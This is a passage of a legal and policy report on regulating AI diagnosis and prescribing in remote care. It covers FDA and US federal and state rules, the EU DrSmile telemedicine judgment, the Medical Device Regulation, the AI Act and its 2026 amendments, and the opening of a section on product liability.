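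UpDoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had cleared its clinical AI platform, which it advertises for "real-time patient care delivery". It is unclear from that phrase how much the software may do without a clinician. The FDA has allowed software to make some narrow diagnoses autonomously since 2018, when it cleared the program for diabetic eye disease. Neither that program nor MODI can take an open-ended complaint, diagnose the problem and choose a drug.

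Generative AI can attempt all of that, and the FDA has only begun to consider how to regulate it. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper that ranks software on two scales: how independently it operates, from giving information to acting by itself, and how much harm a wrong output could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that software used by patients may need stricter controls, because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise a mistake.

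In its announcement, the FDA suggested testing competence before sale. The approach, inspired by how physicians train and qualify, would use benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. This would bring the device regulator closer to judging fitness to practise.

The FDA's discussion paper may take years to become policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance. For earlier kinds of AI, the agency published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance came years after that. The new paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices and how much evidence each level of risk would require. Comments closed on 19 October.

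### H.R. 238: software as a legal prescriber

Federal drug law requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". In Utah's pilots, a human prescriber of record fills that role, at least on paper. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would change the definition of practitioner so that software could qualify.

The bill, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in full in *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), would count an AI system as a practitioner if it met two conditions. A state statute would have to authorise it to prescribe the drug in question, and the FDA would have to have approved, cleared or authorised it through an ordinary device route or the emergency route. LaRocco and colleagues describe the conditions as alternatives, but the bill joins them with "and".

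The word "statute" in the state condition also means that Utah would probably need a new law for its pilots to benefit. A company with a mitigation agreement might claim to meet the condition because Utah's office acts under a statute. But the state has only promised not to punish certain conduct, and a court could easily find that this falls short of authority to prescribe.

The bill does not assign liability, require a clinician to review anything, or set out what the software must do when its confidence is low. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers, most of whom would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the system stopped and passed on low-confidence cases. Support for prescribing without a clinician's sign-off was 23.5% for low-risk refills in patients without complex conditions, and 5% or lower for every kind of new prescription. The exact percentages deserve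 little weight because the researchers recruited through email lists and clinicians have a professional interest in the answer. Even so, support for new prescriptions was so low that a better sample would be unlikely to show a majority.

H.R. 238 entered the House on 7 January 2025 and was still with the Committee on Energy and Commerce in July 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's page *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025). Unless it passes before the current Congress ends at the start of January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

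### Three kinds of state law

State legislatures have moved faster. They received more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the consultancy Manatt Health reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). By the end of July, governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them into law. Many of these laws have little to do with remote diagnosis or prescribing. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) lists chatbot disclosure, software that writes up consultations, and mental health among the subjects on which states differ.

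Illinois banned AI therapy through its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and for support such as drafting notes, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make therapeutic decisions. They must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The rule is clear and easy to enforce against a company that advertises an AI therapist. Its weakness is that it excludes AI from a type of care regardless of performance, so a system that proved safe and effective would have no way to gain permission.

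California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to include a notice that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a human. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. No notice is required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. That exemption is sensible when the review is careful, but it also applies when the review is hasty. Patients who see the notice still don't know whether the advice is good.

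Utah permits experiments through mitigation agreements. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, these agreements are part of a regulatory sandbox, the AI Learning Laboratory, which operates under the state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act. ABC News reports that Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, giving them standing permission rather than a temporary waiver.

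### What a national service has to do

Suppose a company wants to treat bladder infections and offer counselling for anxiety in all fifty states. A chatbot would take the history and a doctor would approve each prescription. The company first has to know where each patient is at every consultation, because a customer who spends a week in another state comes under different law. It then faces questions that different authorities answer:

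| Question | Who answers it | Does one answer cover every state? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software a medical device, and may the company sell it? | The FDA | Yes |
| May this doctor treat this patient? | The medical board where the patient is | No, though the compact speeds up the separate licences |
| May software prescribe without a doctor's review? | State prescribing law, within federal drug law | No |
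| Must the patient be told about the AI? | State legislatures | No |
| How may the company use the patient's answers? | Federal privacy law, plus state law | Only in part |

Based on figures from Ivanova and colleagues, each doctor would need to file ordinary applications in 11 states outside the compact. Privacy protection is also uneven. HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, does not cover some health apps, even some that clinicians recommend. Washington State protects health data that HIPAA leaves out, and Nevada has passed a narrower law.

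The company could switch functions on and off by state, offering AI counselling where the law allows it and blocking it in Illinois. Or it could build one service around the strictest rules, with a notice on every AI message, human therapists and a doctor's approval for every prescription. The single service is cheaper to maintain and less likely to break a recently changed law, but it gives up autonomy even in the few places that would permit it. For now, a cautious national company has good reason to keep requiring a doctor's approval, even if its software works well enough without it.

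### State experiments or one federal rule

Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, which works on common standards, told Tanner that companies facing 50 sets of rules may decide smaller states are "not worth it". Patients in those states might have the fewest doctors. Anderson also asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a program that detects sepsis. There seems to be little reason for the answer to differ between states, since the software and the disease are the same.

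A national regulator also has more relevant expertise than most state offices. ABC News reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees Utah's renewal programme. The FDA can also act across the country against a product that proves dangerous, whereas Utah can only end its own agreement.

The case for state experiments is mainly that they are faster and limit the damage from a mistake. Utah has already produced the first published figures on AI renewals, while H.R. 238 remains in committee and the FDA is still asking questions. If Utah's approach turns out badly, most of the harm will stay within the state, whereas an error in a premature federal rule would affect the whole country. A premature rule could also displace state protections like the Illinois ban before there were federal ones to replace them.

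The White House wants more uniform AI rules, and an executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies, including the Justice Department, to look for state AI laws that obstruct national policy. Under the order, the government could sue states or use federal funding to put pressure on them. The law firm Sheppard Mullin notes that the order does not repeal the states' authority over medical practice or prescribing. An executive order cannot by itself override a state statute, so companies still have to obey the state laws.

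Much of the disagreement would disappear if the federal government tested whether AI systems diagnose accurately and each state decided whether they may prescribe to its residents. One national test could measure accuracy because it is a property of the product. Prescribing is part of medical practice, and states already decide whether nurses and pharmacists may do it. H.R. 238 divides the work this way, but it leaves the content of the test to device law, which the FDA has not yet adapted to generative AI.

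In its comments on the discussion paper, ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, asked for sandboxes run jointly by federal and state authorities, which could start sooner (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The main advantage of joint sandboxes would be comparable evidence. Even Utah's pilots differ in how closely a system must agree with doctors before full prior review ends. If each new state also picks its own measure, running more experiments will not show which system is safer.

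## The DrSmile judgment: which country's rules govern remote care in the EU

When a provider in one EU member state treats a patient in another online, the provider's home country generally makes the rules, whereas American states regulate remote care according to where the patient is. The main authority for the EU rule is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Asunto C-115/24*, usually called the DrSmile case, a judgment of 11 September 2025 in a dispute over teeth straightening.

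### An Austrian dentist and a German clinic

DrSmile is a brand of transparent aligners, removable splints that gradually move the teeth. Urban Technology, a German company, advertised them on a website where customers could book an appointment with a partner dentist near them. One partner was an Austrian dentist the Court called UJ. In her own practice she took the patient's history, explained the treatment, made a 3D scan of the jaw and did any preparatory dental work. She then sent the images and a recommendation to DZK Deutsche Zahnklinik, a company in the same group that ran a licensed dental clinic in Germany.

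The patient had a contract only with DZK, which paid UJ and got the aligners from Urban Technology. DZK followed the treatment through an app, to which patients regularly sent photographs of their teeth. DZK's owners were not dentists. German law allowed that, but Austrian law requires every partner in a dental group practice to be a dentist and requires dentists to practise personally and directly.

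The Austrian Dental Chamber sued to stop UJ from taking part in dentistry carried out in Austria by foreign companies that lacked Austrian authorisation. A court in Klagenfurt refused an interim injunction. An appeal court in Graz largely granted it, reasoning that DZK was practising in Austria through UJ as its agent. The Austrian Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice which country's law applied.

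### How the Court reached its answer

The starting point was the European Union's *Directive 2011/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), which covers patients who get care from another member state. Such care must follow the law of the "Member State of treatment", normally the country where the patient is treated. Article 3(d) makes an exception for telemedicine, which counts as provided in the country where the provider is established. The directive does not define telemedicine, so the judges had to work out a definition.

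The judges began with the ordinary meaning of "telemedicine", in which "tele" refers to distance. Because the telemedicine rule is an exception, they read it narrowly. They also drew on the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000, under which an examination in a doctor's surgery is not a service "at a distance" even if the doctor uses electronic equipment. A European Commission paper from 2008 supported the same reading. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Defining borders in borderless care* describes how the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had relied on that paper's definition, in which the health professional and the patient are in different places.

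The Court concluded that cross-border telemedicine is care that a provider in one member state gives to a patient insured in another, without the two being physically in the same place. In the English wording that Pinsent Masons quotes, the provider must give this care "exclusively" through information and communication technology.

The remaining question was how to classify a treatment that was partly online and partly in person. Austria and the Dental Chamber argued that none of it was telemedicine because the essential part took place in person. The Austrian Supreme Court had asked whether the online part had to predominate for the treatment to count as telemedicine. The Court of Justice rejected that test and classified each service separately. DZK's remote care was telemedicine, even though it belonged to the same treatment as UJ's scan, which was not telemedicine because she and the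 patient were in the same room.

The Court declined to treat the whole as one service, although its earlier cases about online platforms, including Airbnb, gave some support for doing so. In those cases, it had held that an online booking service can lose its separate legal status when it is only part of a larger service. The judges distinguished those cases because each item of healthcare requires its own professional skills and has its own technical demands. They also cited a 2010 judgment that had separated the online sale of contact lenses from their delivery.

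Their practical reason is more convincing. If the rules for the online part governed the whole treatment, an Austrian dentist examining an Austrian patient in Austria would have to follow German rules on hygiene, safety and liability. But it is debatable how independent the two parts were. DZK's remote care began with UJ's scan, and patients had one contract covering everything. The Court held that the contract did not matter, so UJ was the provider of the care she gave, even though the patient had no agreement with her.

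| Part of the treatment | Provider | Telemedicine? | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, explanation, 3D scan and preparatory work | UJ, in her practice in Austria | No | Austrian |
| Remote care, including follow-up through the app | DZK, from Germany | Yes | German |

The Court last considered the EU directive on professional qualifications, under which a professional who moves temporarily to another member state to work must obey many of that country's professional rules. It held that a remote provider does not move, because only the service crosses the border. It also rejected the idea that DZK had moved to Austria through UJ. The judges considered it artificial to treat care that UJ gave in her own practice as given by a German company merely because of a contract between them.

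The Court did not decide whether Austria's requirements for dentists were compatible with the freedom to provide services, because those requirements did not apply to DZK's telemedicine and UJ's own work had no cross-border element. The Austrian courts still had to decide whether she had broken Austrian rules on cooperation. But the judgment had greatly weakened the chamber's main argument, that she was helping a foreign company to practise dentistry in Austria.

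### What the country-of-origin rule covers

A telemedicine provider must comply with the law of the member state where it is established, including that state's guidelines and standards on quality and safety, and with EU safety legislation. The Court held that Article 3(d) applies to everything the directive regulates, although some had read it as a rule about which insurer pays. The Court also found the same country-of-origin rule in the e-commerce directive, which covers the qualifications and authorisations a provider needs as well.

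This means doctors do not need a second licence for cross-border care, as they usually do in the United States. The Vienna medical chamber (Ärztekammer für Wien) told its members in *EuGH C‑115/24* (2025) that a doctor with the right to practise at home need not also meet the professional rules of the patient's country for purely remote work. The rule applies only between member states, so a clinic in the United States cannot rely on it to treat patients in Austria. Australia, by contrast, applies its privacy and consumer laws to overseas companies that offer telehealth to its residents, as Hall & Wilcox's *Cross-border healthcare provided via telemedicine* explains.

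The patient's country still controls what its public insurance pays for. It reimburses only care that it would cover at home, up to the amount it would have paid there, and it may impose the same conditions as at home, such as an assessment by the patient's family doctor. It must also provide the same follow-up care as if the treatment had taken place at home. If a remote provider's treatment goes wrong, the patient's health system may therefore have to do much of the work of correcting it, even though it had no control over the provider's standards.

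### Objections and replies

Critics worry that companies will set up wherever the rules are loosest and serve the whole EU from there. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm that advises such companies, presents much the same prospect as an opportunity. It expects member states with less strict requirements than Germany to become attractive bases for telemedicine platforms, and competition between locations to grow.

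The usual argument for applying the home state's rules is legal certainty. If the patient's location decided which rules applied, a clinic serving the whole EU would have to follow 27 sets of professional rules, and small countries might get no service. Under the directive, the home state must also apply its quality standards to foreign patients' care and ensure that providers have liability insurance or an equivalent. The e-commerce directive lets the patient's country act against a particular online service to protect public health, but it must normally first ask the home state to act and notify the Commission.

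These safeguards offer some protection, but they are slow and depend on a home authority spending money to protect patients in other countries. Control over reimbursement gives little protection when patients pay for their own care, as many customers of online clinics do. How much harm this causes is unknown. The Court decided the case on the text and purpose of the directives, and its judgment does not compare how patients fare under different national standards.

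The objection about complaints is harder to answer. When a DrSmile patient ends up with a damaged tooth, Austrian professional rules apply if UJ's scan or preparatory work was at fault, and German rules apply if DZK missed a warning sign in the photographs. The patient may not know which of them made the mistake, and each can blame the other.

Every member state must have a transparent complaints procedure and a national contact point that explains it. The contact point can also confirm whether a particular provider has the right to practise, but it does not decide complaints. The directive does not oblige a country to give information in foreign languages. It leaves in place the separate EU rules on which country's law governs a contract or a claim for injury. A court might therefore judge a patient's claim under one country's law when another country's law governs the provider's licence.

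Taylor Wessing notes that the judgment leaves providers in Germany who treat patients in Germany under the narrow German rules on telemedicine, because EU law allows a country to treat its own providers less favourably in this way. A doctor in Germany may therefore have less freedom to treat a patient there online than a doctor in Ireland has. German lawmakers could respond by loosening the domestic rules, but they may also have other ways to protect German standards, such as the advertising law that the Court must now consider.

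EU lawmakers could replace the rule with a more detailed one, but they dropped an article on telemedicine from the European Health Data Space, the regulation on sharing health records.

### May Germany ban the advertising?

A German platform offers diagnosis and treatment for erectile dysfunction, premature ejaculation, hair loss and acne. According to Taylor Wessing's *Request for a preliminary ruling by Federal Court of Justice* (2026), patients with erectile dysfunction fill in an online questionnaire about their symptoms, health, intolerances and medicines. Doctors in Ireland read the answers, issue a private prescription and forward it to a mail-order pharmacy. The patient and the doctor never meet in person or talk by phone or video.

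An association that represents medical bodies, doctors and clinics in matters of fair competition sued the platform over its advertising. Section 9 of the German Drug Advertising Act generally bans advertising for remote treatment. It makes an exception for treatment through communication media if, by generally recognised professional standards, the patient does not need personal contact with a doctor.

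A regional court in Munich dismissed the claim, but the higher court there accepted it. The appeal judges found that erectile dysfunction generally calls for a personal consultation, because it can have psychological causes and the patient may need psychotherapy. They considered it irrelevant whether Irish or German professional law allowed the treatment. On their reading, even a treatment that a German doctor may lawfully give can be illegal to advertise.

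On 26 March 2026 the German Federal Court of Justice paused the case and referred it to the Court of Justice of the European Union (Case C-265/26). The German judges consider that the ban restricts cross-border services, which Article 56 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union protects. They ask whether the particular risks of remote treatment allow Germany to justify that restriction on public health grounds when the doctors are established in another member state.

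The DrSmile judgment does not settle this. Under it, the Irish doctors follow Irish law when they treat a German patient. But the defendant is a German company advertising in Germany, so the country-of-origin rule does not exempt it from German law. That may be why the German court based its question on the treaty.

The platform's best argument is that the ban protects patients inconsistently, because a German patient may lawfully get the treatment from Ireland and the law only makes the service harder to find. Germany can answer that this makes the measure proportionate, since it leaves the treatment available to people who look for it while stopping companies from promoting a method that the German medical profession considers inadequate. Germany's answer is stronger for erectile dysfunction, where the Munich court identified a specific risk in skipping the conversation, than it would be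 for a complaint that doctors can assess well with a questionnaire.

heise online's *Diagnosis via click* reports that critics fear weaker standards of medical care if the ban falls, while supporters point to easier access. The case still appears to be pending. The DrSmile case took almost 20 months from the Austrian reference to the judgment, and the same pace would put this ruling in late 2027. If Germany wins, a member state will be able to restrict the marketing of remote care that falls short of its own medical standards, including care that relies on AI questionnaires, even though it cannot regulate the foreign doctors directly.

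### A company with no clinician

Both cases involve licensed dentists or doctors. Now suppose that the woman with the bladder infection lives in Austria and is insured there. A company in another member state runs an AI system that questions her through an app and tells her what illness she has. No licensed clinician takes part. To claim that only its home country's law applies under the European Union directive, the company would need three premises:

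1. What it supplies is healthcare.
2. It is a healthcare provider established in a member state.
3. It supplies the care exclusively at a distance, through information and communication technology.

The third premise is easy to accept, since the woman uses only an app. The second is partly plausible. Under Article 3(g), a provider can be a company, and DZK was one whose owners were not dentists. But a provider must be "legally providing healthcare", so the company has to comply with its home country's law. If that law reserves diagnosis for doctors, the claim fails. Even if it does not, the second premise depends on the first, because a company that supplies no healthcare cannot be a healthcare provider.

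The first premise is the weakest. Article 3(a) defines healthcare as health services "provided by health professionals". Article 3(f) defines these as doctors, nurses, dentists, midwives, pharmacists and other professionals whose work the law restricts to a regulated profession. Neither software nor the engineers who maintain it fit this definition. DZK met the requirement because dentists treated the patients at its clinic.

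A health professional can also be a "person considered to be a health professional" under the law of the country of treatment. The Court observed that DZK did not have that status under Austrian dentistry law, which may imply that a national law could give it to a company. A member state might therefore be able to pass a statute recognising an authorised AI company as a health professional, much as H.R. 238 would let software count as a practitioner in the United States.

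Whether Austria would have to accept that status is unclear, because the definitions are circular. The law of the country of treatment determines who is a health professional. For telemedicine, the country of treatment is the provider's home country, but a service is telemedicine only if a health professional provides it. Otherwise the ordinary rule applies, and the country of treatment is probably Austria, which has not recognised the company. The Court read the telemedicine exception narrowly, so it would probably not let one member state extend it to software for the entire EU.

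Without such a statute, the company is not a healthcare provider under the directive, and with one, its status is doubtful. The directive is clearer on prescribing. Article 3(k) requires a prescription to be issued by a member of a regulated health profession, and does not include other people whom national law recognises as health professionals. An antibiotic prescription issued by the AI system alone would not qualify, and the directive would not oblige Austrian pharmacies to honour it.

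The company might still reach the same result through the e-commerce directive. That directive covers services that a business normally provides for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the customer's request, and it does not require a health professional to be involved. The Court held that each directive, within its own scope, independently makes the law of the provider's country apply. An AI company could therefore argue that its home country's rules on qualifications and authorisation apply, even though it supplies no healthcare in the legal sense.

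The woman would then be worse off than a patient of a real clinic. The company would benefit from the country-of-origin rule, but the directive on patients' rights would not guarantee her a copy of her record, a complaints procedure or a provider with liability insurance. Nothing in the DrSmile judgment suggests that the judges intended this, but the texts allow it.

Austria would have some defences. The e-commerce directive does not cover medical advice that requires a physical examination, so Austria could argue that a possible kidney infection requires one. The directive excludes medical consultations by telephone, and that exclusion might apply to an AI system that speaks to patients on an ordinary phone line. Austria could also use the public health exception after asking the company's home state to act. EU device law would apply to the software in any case, but it would not govern who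 may practise medicine.

The company could try to avoid these doubts by putting one doctor's name on every diagnosis. Utah's pilots have a prescriber of record for a similar purpose. The directive does not specify how closely a health professional must be involved, so a named doctor might be enough. But the Court did not accept that a contract between UJ and DZK made UJ's work DZK's. By the same reasoning, a court could refuse to treat the AI system's diagnosis as the work of a doctor who never saw the case.

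## The EU AI Act and the medical device rules

EU product law applies to the company's software regardless of which country's medical law governs the service. The two most important regulations are the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017, which sets the conditions for selling medical devices in the EU, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

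Suppose the company now supplies its system to an online clinic. The system questions the clinic's patients about their symptoms and proposes a diagnosis, which a doctor at the clinic can accept or reject.

### From intended purpose to risk class

The MDR covers the system only if its intended purpose is medical. Regulators determine that purpose from the label, instructions and advertising. A company that offers to find the cause of a patient's symptoms has declared a diagnostic purpose, and a line in the terms of service calling the result general information would probably not change that. If the company builds its service on another firm's general language model, it becomes the manufacturer of the device, because it supplied the medical purpose.

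The MDR still applies when the software runs on a server outside the EU. Article 6 covers any device that a business uses to provide an online diagnostic service to someone in the EU, even if the business never sells the device and charges nothing for the service. An American clinic therefore has to comply with the MDR if it uses software to diagnose patients in Austria.

The MDR sorts devices into four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Under Rule 11, software that provides information used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa. According to slides from the German medical technology association BVMed (2026), it moves up to class IIb if those decisions could seriously harm a person's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The class also depends on how directly the software's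 output determines the decision, according to guidance from the national device authorities.

The class therefore depends heavily on which complaints the service accepts. A service limited to hay fever would probably be in class IIa. One for urinary infections could be in class IIb, because a missed kidney infection can make a patient seriously ill. A service that accepts any complaint, including chest pain, would be hard to keep out of class III. A manufacturer can lower the class by narrowing the list of complaints, much as Utah limits risk with a formulary.

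For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares conformity itself. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a national authority, has to assess the device before sale. The body examines the manufacturer's quality management and technical documentation, including the clinical evidence, and audits the manufacturer every year afterwards. The MDR has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that shows a professional its reasons, so involving the clinic's doctor does not exempt the system from device law.

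### How device law triggers the AI Act

The AI Act relies on the MDR's classification. Taylor Wessing explains that an AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as the MDR, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. Most AI medical devices need assessment by a notified body, so they are automatically high-risk. These include the diagnostic service, which Rule 11 puts in class IIa or higher.

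Annex III separately lists uses that are high-risk whatever the device class. They include evaluating emergency calls and triaging patients in emergency care. A chatbot that decides who reaches an emergency doctor first is probably covered. It is less clear whether a chatbot performs emergency triage when it offers the woman with fever and back pain a same-day appointment. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The final version may clarify such cases.

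### What the maker and the clinic must do

The AI Act calls the maker the "provider" and the clinic the "deployer". Each has its own duties:

| Subject | Maker | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the product's life | Use the maker's information in any data protection impact assessment it has to carry out |
| Data quality | Train and test on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended patients | Make sure that any input data it controls suit the intended purpose |
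| Logging | Build in automatic records of events | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Information for users | Write instructions that state the system's accuracy, limits and known risks | Follow the instructions |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assign overseers who have the competence, training and authority to do so |
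| Monitoring | Collect and analyse performance data after sale | Watch the system in use, and suspend it and alert the maker if it seems dangerous |

The maker must also meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep technical documentation.

The AI Act's data requirements are demanding for remote care, because the maker has to account for the setting in which people will use the system. Hospital records contain examination findings and laboratory results in medical language, while a patient at home describes her pain in her own words and may not mention her medicines. A maker that tested its system only on hospital records would struggle to show that the data were representative.

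Under the AI Act's oversight duty, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. The Act does not require the overseer to be a doctor, or anyone to approve each diagnosis before the patient receives it. A clinic that checked one case in ten afterwards, as in the later stages of Utah's pilots, could therefore argue that it complied.

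Many of the maker's duties overlap with the MDR, which already requires risk management, clinical evidence, instructions and monitoring after sale. The AI Act adds detail on training data, logs and design for human oversight. The clinic's duties are mostly new, since the MDR mainly regulates manufacturers, importers and distributors.

Whether or not a chatbot is high-risk, its provider has also had to design it, since 2 August 2026, so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

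### The failed talks of April and the agreement of May

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments that would delay the high-risk requirements because the technical standards for meeting them were not ready. The main dispute over medical devices concerned the two sections of Annex I. Products covered by the laws in Section A must meet the high-risk requirements directly. For products in Section B, almost none of the AI Act applies directly, and the EU instead writes AI requirements into the law for that sector.

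On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move medical devices to Section B. MedTech Europe, the industry's European association, describes this as full integration of the AI requirements into sectoral law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep both sets of requirements.

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle such differences in closed negotiations known as trilogues. According to Mondaq, the negotiators had expected to finish in late April but could not agree on Annex I. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that talks failed on 29 April and that the negotiators reached an agreement on 7 May, after nine hours of talks. They exempted AI in machinery from dual regulation but refused to exempt AI in medical devices.

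Parliament formally adopted the agreed text on 16 June, replacing its March amendments (European Parliament, 2026). According to the law firm Garrigues, the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. Its title lists the AI Act and the regulations on aviation safety and machinery as the laws it amends. It leaves the MDR unchanged.

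The high-risk duties now apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They apply to the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency triage, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A company whose chatbot triages emergency patients may therefore have to comply eight months before one whose chatbot only proposes diagnoses. Systems already on the market when the duties begin generally have to comply only if the maker later changes their design significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early, though an AI service that changes often may soon lose the exemption.

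The amendment also narrows the term "safety component". Taylor Wessing explains that an AI function used only for convenience or efficiency will no longer be high-risk merely because it is part of a regulated device, unless its failure would endanger someone. This change could benefit an AI tool that books the clinic's appointments, but not the diagnostic system, because that system is the device.

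The Commission also gains the power to limit particular AI Act requirements where the MDR already imposes equivalent ones. Until it does so, manufacturers must satisfy both laws. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. The duties on a diagnostic service do remain largely the same, but this power could matter a good deal if the Commission uses it before August 2028.

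### One set of rules or two

MedTech Europe now sees a separate revision of the device rules as critical to achieving its demands. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission proposed this revision on 16 December 2025, after an evaluation found that the current rules had caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices. The proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, a change the Council refused in the omnibus talks.

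The industry argues that the risk from medical software cannot be separated from the device, so one law should deal with it. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company that develops AI software to detect cancer in pathology images. The MDR already requires the company to demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the software after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association argues that a separate assessment of the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check.

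The AI Act does not require a separate assessment for AI software that a notified body already assesses as a medical device. Under Article 43, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, and Article 8 lets the manufacturer combine the documentation. Some duplication remains, because the manufacturer has to follow two sets of definitions, standards and guidance, and these may conflict.

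Capacity is a stronger argument. In March 2026, BVMed's *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026) pointed out that countries had still not designated all the authorities the AI Act needs, and that notified bodies authorised under it were not yet available. By itself, this supports the delay the industry has now received rather than a permanent exemption. But notified bodies were already short of capacity, which the European Commission cites as one reason the EU gave certain existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to meet the MDR. The AI duties will begin five months before the last of those deadlines, when notified bodies may be busiest.

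The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) makes the main case for keeping the AI Act's duties. It wants the EU either to drop the move to Section B or to write the high-risk requirements into the MDR. It counts Article 26, which contains the clinic's duties, among those requirements. If medical devices moved to Section B and nothing replaced that article, EU product law would no longer require the online clinic to appoint a trained overseer or suspend a system that seemed dangerous. The association also warns that the move must not take effect before the replacement rules do, because patients would have less protection in the meantime.

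The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, and manufacturers would save money without them.

Industry has the better case on the maker's duties, most of which could fit into the device assessment without loss, while the doctors have the better case on the clinic's duties, which have no real counterpart in the MDR. The Bundesärztekammer would accept a single law containing both sets of duties, so the two positions are compatible. The rules for machinery are a partial precedent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, delegated acts (detailed rules adopted by the Commission) have to provide protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. A similar arrangement for medical devices would also need to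 cover the clinics that use them.

Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee's version largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband complained about exemptions on the day of the vote, which suggests that the committee also kept the move to Section B. On 8 December the governments agreed their position in the Council. According to The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026), it includes plans to streamline the rules for devices that use AI and would end routine five-year recertification for most devices. The TÜV-Verband criticised the position that day in its statement *Medizinprodukte* for lowering AI safety requirements, so the Council may have softened its stance since May.

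Negotiations can start once Parliament has adopted its position, and a final law is unlikely before 2027. If that law moves medical devices to Section B before August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk duties will never apply directly to the diagnostic service. The Commission's proposal would also rewrite Rule 11, as BVMed notes in its slides. Software that dropped from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body, so it would stop being high-risk under Article 6(1).

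### What a certificate leaves to national law

If the notified body finds the evidence for the diagnostic system convincing and issues a certificate, the company may sell the system throughout the EU. Whether software may diagnose a patient by itself still depends on national law, which decides who may perform medical acts such as diagnosis.

Both regulations preserve that division. Under Article 1, the MDR does not affect national law on the delivery of health care, including rules that only certain professionals may use a device. Article 6 brings online diagnostic services under the MDR but does not change national law on the practice of medicine. According to a recital of the AI Act, classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU or national laws.

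A notified body could in principle certify the system for use without a doctor. A member state that reserves diagnosis for doctors could still stop its own clinics from using the system that way. An EU company needs the notified body to certify this use and national medical law to allow it, and no procedure connects the two.

The General Data Protection Regulation's (GDPR) restriction on solely automated decisions still applies to a certified system, because Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the GDPR in force.

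If the maker's instructions require a doctor to confirm every diagnosis, a clinic that drops this step will breach its duty under the AI Act to follow them, once that duty applies. But neither regulation sets a minimum time for reading a case or a maximum number of cases per shift, so a doctor who approves a diagnosis every twenty seconds may satisfy instructions that require only a confirmation.

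## The EU Product Liability Directive and a missed diagnosis

A patient whom the clinic's system misdiagnoses has to bring a claim to be compensated, because the rules on certificates, oversight and logs do not provide compensation. The claim is usually either a fault claim, which in medicine normally means malpractice, or a product claim, in which the manufacturer of a defective product is liable even if it was careful.

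Each country sets its own fault rules. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explainability matters* that claims against doctors usually fall under tort law, where the patient must prove negligence. Claims against hospitals usually fall under contract law, which typically presumes fault unless the hospital proves that it took care.

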